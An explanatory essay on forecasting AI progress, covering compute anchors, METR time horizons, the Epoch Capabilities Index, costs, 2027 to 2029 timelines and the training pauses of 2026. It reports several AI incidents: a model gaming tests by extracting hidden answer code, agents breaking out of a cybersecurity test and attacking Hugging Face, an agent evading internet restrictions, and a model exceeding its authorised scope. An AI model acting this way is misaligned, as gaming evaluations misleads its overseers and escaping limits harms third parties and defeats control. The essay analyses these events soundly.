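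The blogger Nostalgebraist had already objected that Cotra's forecast depended mostly on assuming that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that its figure for algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought her forecast was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. She had given transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date of today's median forecast, and a wider range of growth rates would have raised that chance.

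### Two verdicts on compute-based forecasting

Forecasters who based their predictions on computing power foresaw rapid progress when many others didn't. In 1998 Moravec wrote that many experienced AI researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. He argued that the field had seemed stuck because the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, and that progress would follow once they sped up. In 2020 Cotra assumed an 80% chance that the methods of the day would produce transformative AI if developers scaled them up far enough. Much of the progress in AI since then has come from larger training runs, as she expected.

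Comparing hardware with brains explains little about how that progress came about. Moravec expected it to come through cheap robots, and he ranked social interaction, locomotion and hand–eye coordination among the last skills machines would master. Instead, language models trained in large data centres learned to converse years before robots could do ordinary housework. Estimates of the brain's speed gave no reason to expect that predicting text would teach a model to write programs or prove theorems.

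The anchors also had surprisingly little influence on Cotra's date. Astral Codex Ten reports that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the one for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. It leaves open whether this was good design or luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had rejected the anchors as a basis for any date. He expected a shorter wait because researchers would look for a new approach if the current one was slow to produce results. No such replacement has appeared, but his doubts about the anchors look justified. Cotra's successes came mainly from her assumption that scaling would work, which she could have made without estimating the brain's speed.

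Forecasters have since moved away from estimates based on the brain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She based this on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, still estimates how much effective compute is needed to automate coding, but bases the estimate on the measured abilities of existing models.

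## Are trends in AI capability a better guide than trends in hardware?

Capability trends are a better guide for the next year or two, at least for work that resembles the tests. They show what AI systems can already do, so forecasters don't have to guess how much computing transformative AI needs. Further ahead, capability trends are about as fragile as hardware trends, and their units are harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. Over two years, those rates give forecasts that differ 22-fold.

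Forecasters who start from test results also don't need separate trends for chips, budgets and algorithms, because improvements in all three raise the scores. But they still have to decide which score would be enough. A model that can complete a month-long programming task might automate most AI research or only a small part of it. Capability has also risen while training compute grew about fivefold a year. Slower growth in compute would probably slow capability too, and forecasters could not predict that slowdown from past test scores.

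### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

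According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to finish it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

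chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which can be far shorter than *h*. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

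A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
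| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

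### One starting value, three forecasts

METR (2026) gave a doubling time for each of three start dates in its January table. The table below applies each doubling time to the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, using METR's figure of 167 hours for a working month.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 160 hours (1 month) | February 2028 |
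| 2023 | 131 days | about 570 hours (3.4 months) | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 3,500 hours (21 months) | January 2027 |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. METR's January update enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

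Some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed that range between mid-2024 and early 2025, just after the start of METR's fastest trend. But the horizon still doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, so this effect can explain only part of the acceleration.

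Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers on contrived tasks. This is a good reason to distrust any single horizon, but a weaker objection to the trend. If METR's workers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this reply. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic timing error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger workers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias, which could change the doubling time too.

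### Too few long tasks

The March correction concerned a penalty in METR's curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. In the same post, METR (2026) reported that counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9, although such a model would be better than the real one. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

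METR has too few long tasks to estimate the curve precisely there. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. A few results can therefore change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering problems on which the model did unusually well.

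Cheating created a larger problem in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
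| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these values a robust measurement. The first follows METR's standard rule, but may be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The gap between the first and last values is more than four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate.

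METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

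### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values, because other models that took both tests link them.

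The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI dates a break in the trend to April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by about 90%, from eight points a year to roughly 15. A later estimate puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Public models therefore kept improving at a steady, faster pace after the break.

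But the ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to choose them. Adding 50 to every *C* and *D* changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving every *α*. The spacing of the points also depends on the curve Epoch AI assumed, so a gain from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large as one from 150 to 160. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them.

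Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and at eight points a year, every seven and a half. The same progress is linear on Epoch AI's scale and exponential on METR's. Whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale used, which is not the case for transistor counts.

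Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration on four separate measures and found it on three. Those three mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models in these fields. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a change there.

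### Pre-training loss and real research work

Another measure shows almost no progress over the same years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a chart of how well the company's models predict unseen text after pre-training, and proposed this measure as a shared standard. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then a sharp improvement. METR's horizon rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone. The measures can both be right, because Pachocki's leaves out the gains from post-training.

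It is harder to tell how well test scores predict useful work. In its own studies, METR found that models' time horizons were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight (METR, 2026). Even within AI research, the tests differ from the work because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while researchers' tasks often depend on knowledge of a project and on other people.

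OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed more than half the tasks in both groups, though these were far shorter than the 16 hours METR had measured for Mythos Preview in March. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

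Naam focuses on the 80% success rate. He calculates that agents reached it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast, but that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

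Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but this depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The table below shows the results of fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 18 months |

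Two data points per month are weak evidence, and the 80% values lie well below the range of the data, although the October value matches Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents got much better at tasks they used to fail but hardly more reliable on short ones. In that case, Naam is right that reliable delegation has improved slowly, but a researcher who can check the output and try again benefits from the faster trend. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

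### The price of AI output

Most capability charts leave out what each result cost. AI companies charge by the token, so the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If a new model's tokens are a tenth of the price of the old model's, but it writes 20 times as many while reasoning, each task costs twice as much.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. But running the benchmarks with the best available models was getting more expensive, because the best scores came from larger models and longer chains of reasoning.

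The choice of period also affects price trends. In August 2026, Zhu compared the declines in price per task and price per token, and found that price per task fell faster over one period and more slowly over another. A forecaster who extrapolates the faster decline from the more favourable period can make AI labour look almost free within a few years.

Cheap tokens have done little to reduce total costs, as spending inside OpenAI shows. At list prices, the median researcher's use of AI reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month. That would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The top 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Part of the recent gain in what AI gets done therefore comes from buying more of it, as with training compute, and that part can keep growing only while budgets grow.

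### What forecasters expect for 2027 to 2029

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend continued, in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

Expected timelines shortened again after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

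Daniel Kokotajlo, head of AI Futures, concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz welcomed the shift but put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

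Outsiders can't check much of the new evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The acceleration is also hard to see without unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise unchanged growth. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, far more than the 1.9-fold gain in pace. Staff may overestimate their own productivity, and working faster may leave them waiting longer for experiments to finish.

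Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. According to Expansión, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

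These dates are partly forecasts of different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas AI Futures focuses primarily on AI research. The panel also answered before METR's November report, and the institute thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks.

The two sides disagree about whether progress on tasks a computer can check will carry over to research that needs judgement, quickly enough for AI to accelerate its own development. If performance on real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, the delay is five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, adding a fixed delay can't correct the forecast. According to METR's note on limitations, changing one assumption in AI Futures' model,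 about how much harder each successive doubling becomes, moves the date of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

OpenAI's figures and METR's tests of judgement suggest that people who expect slower progress are closer to right about what AI can do unaided today. But agents' success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so these results don't justify forecasting that automated AI research will arrive only in 2050. A large further acceleration in 2027 looks possible but less likely than Kokotajlo expects, because it needs judgement, reliability and computing capacity to improve together.

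### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also change a capability trend by pausing training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

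OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models in September after another agent evaded its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

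The pauses so far would be almost invisible on METR's chart. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a two-week halt to all progress leaves it about 10% lower than it would have been, which is far less than the error in any single measurement. A six-month halt would leave it about 75% lower. If a developer shelves a model instead, the public trend flattens, but the developer still has the more capable system and can use it for research.

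Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat, which engineers could have calculated in advance. No similar calculation can predict whether companies or governments will halt AI training, and the data from before 2026 contain hardly any such decisions. The more dangerous the next models appear, the more reason developers have to slow down, so a forecast of very rapid progress should allow for a deliberate pause.
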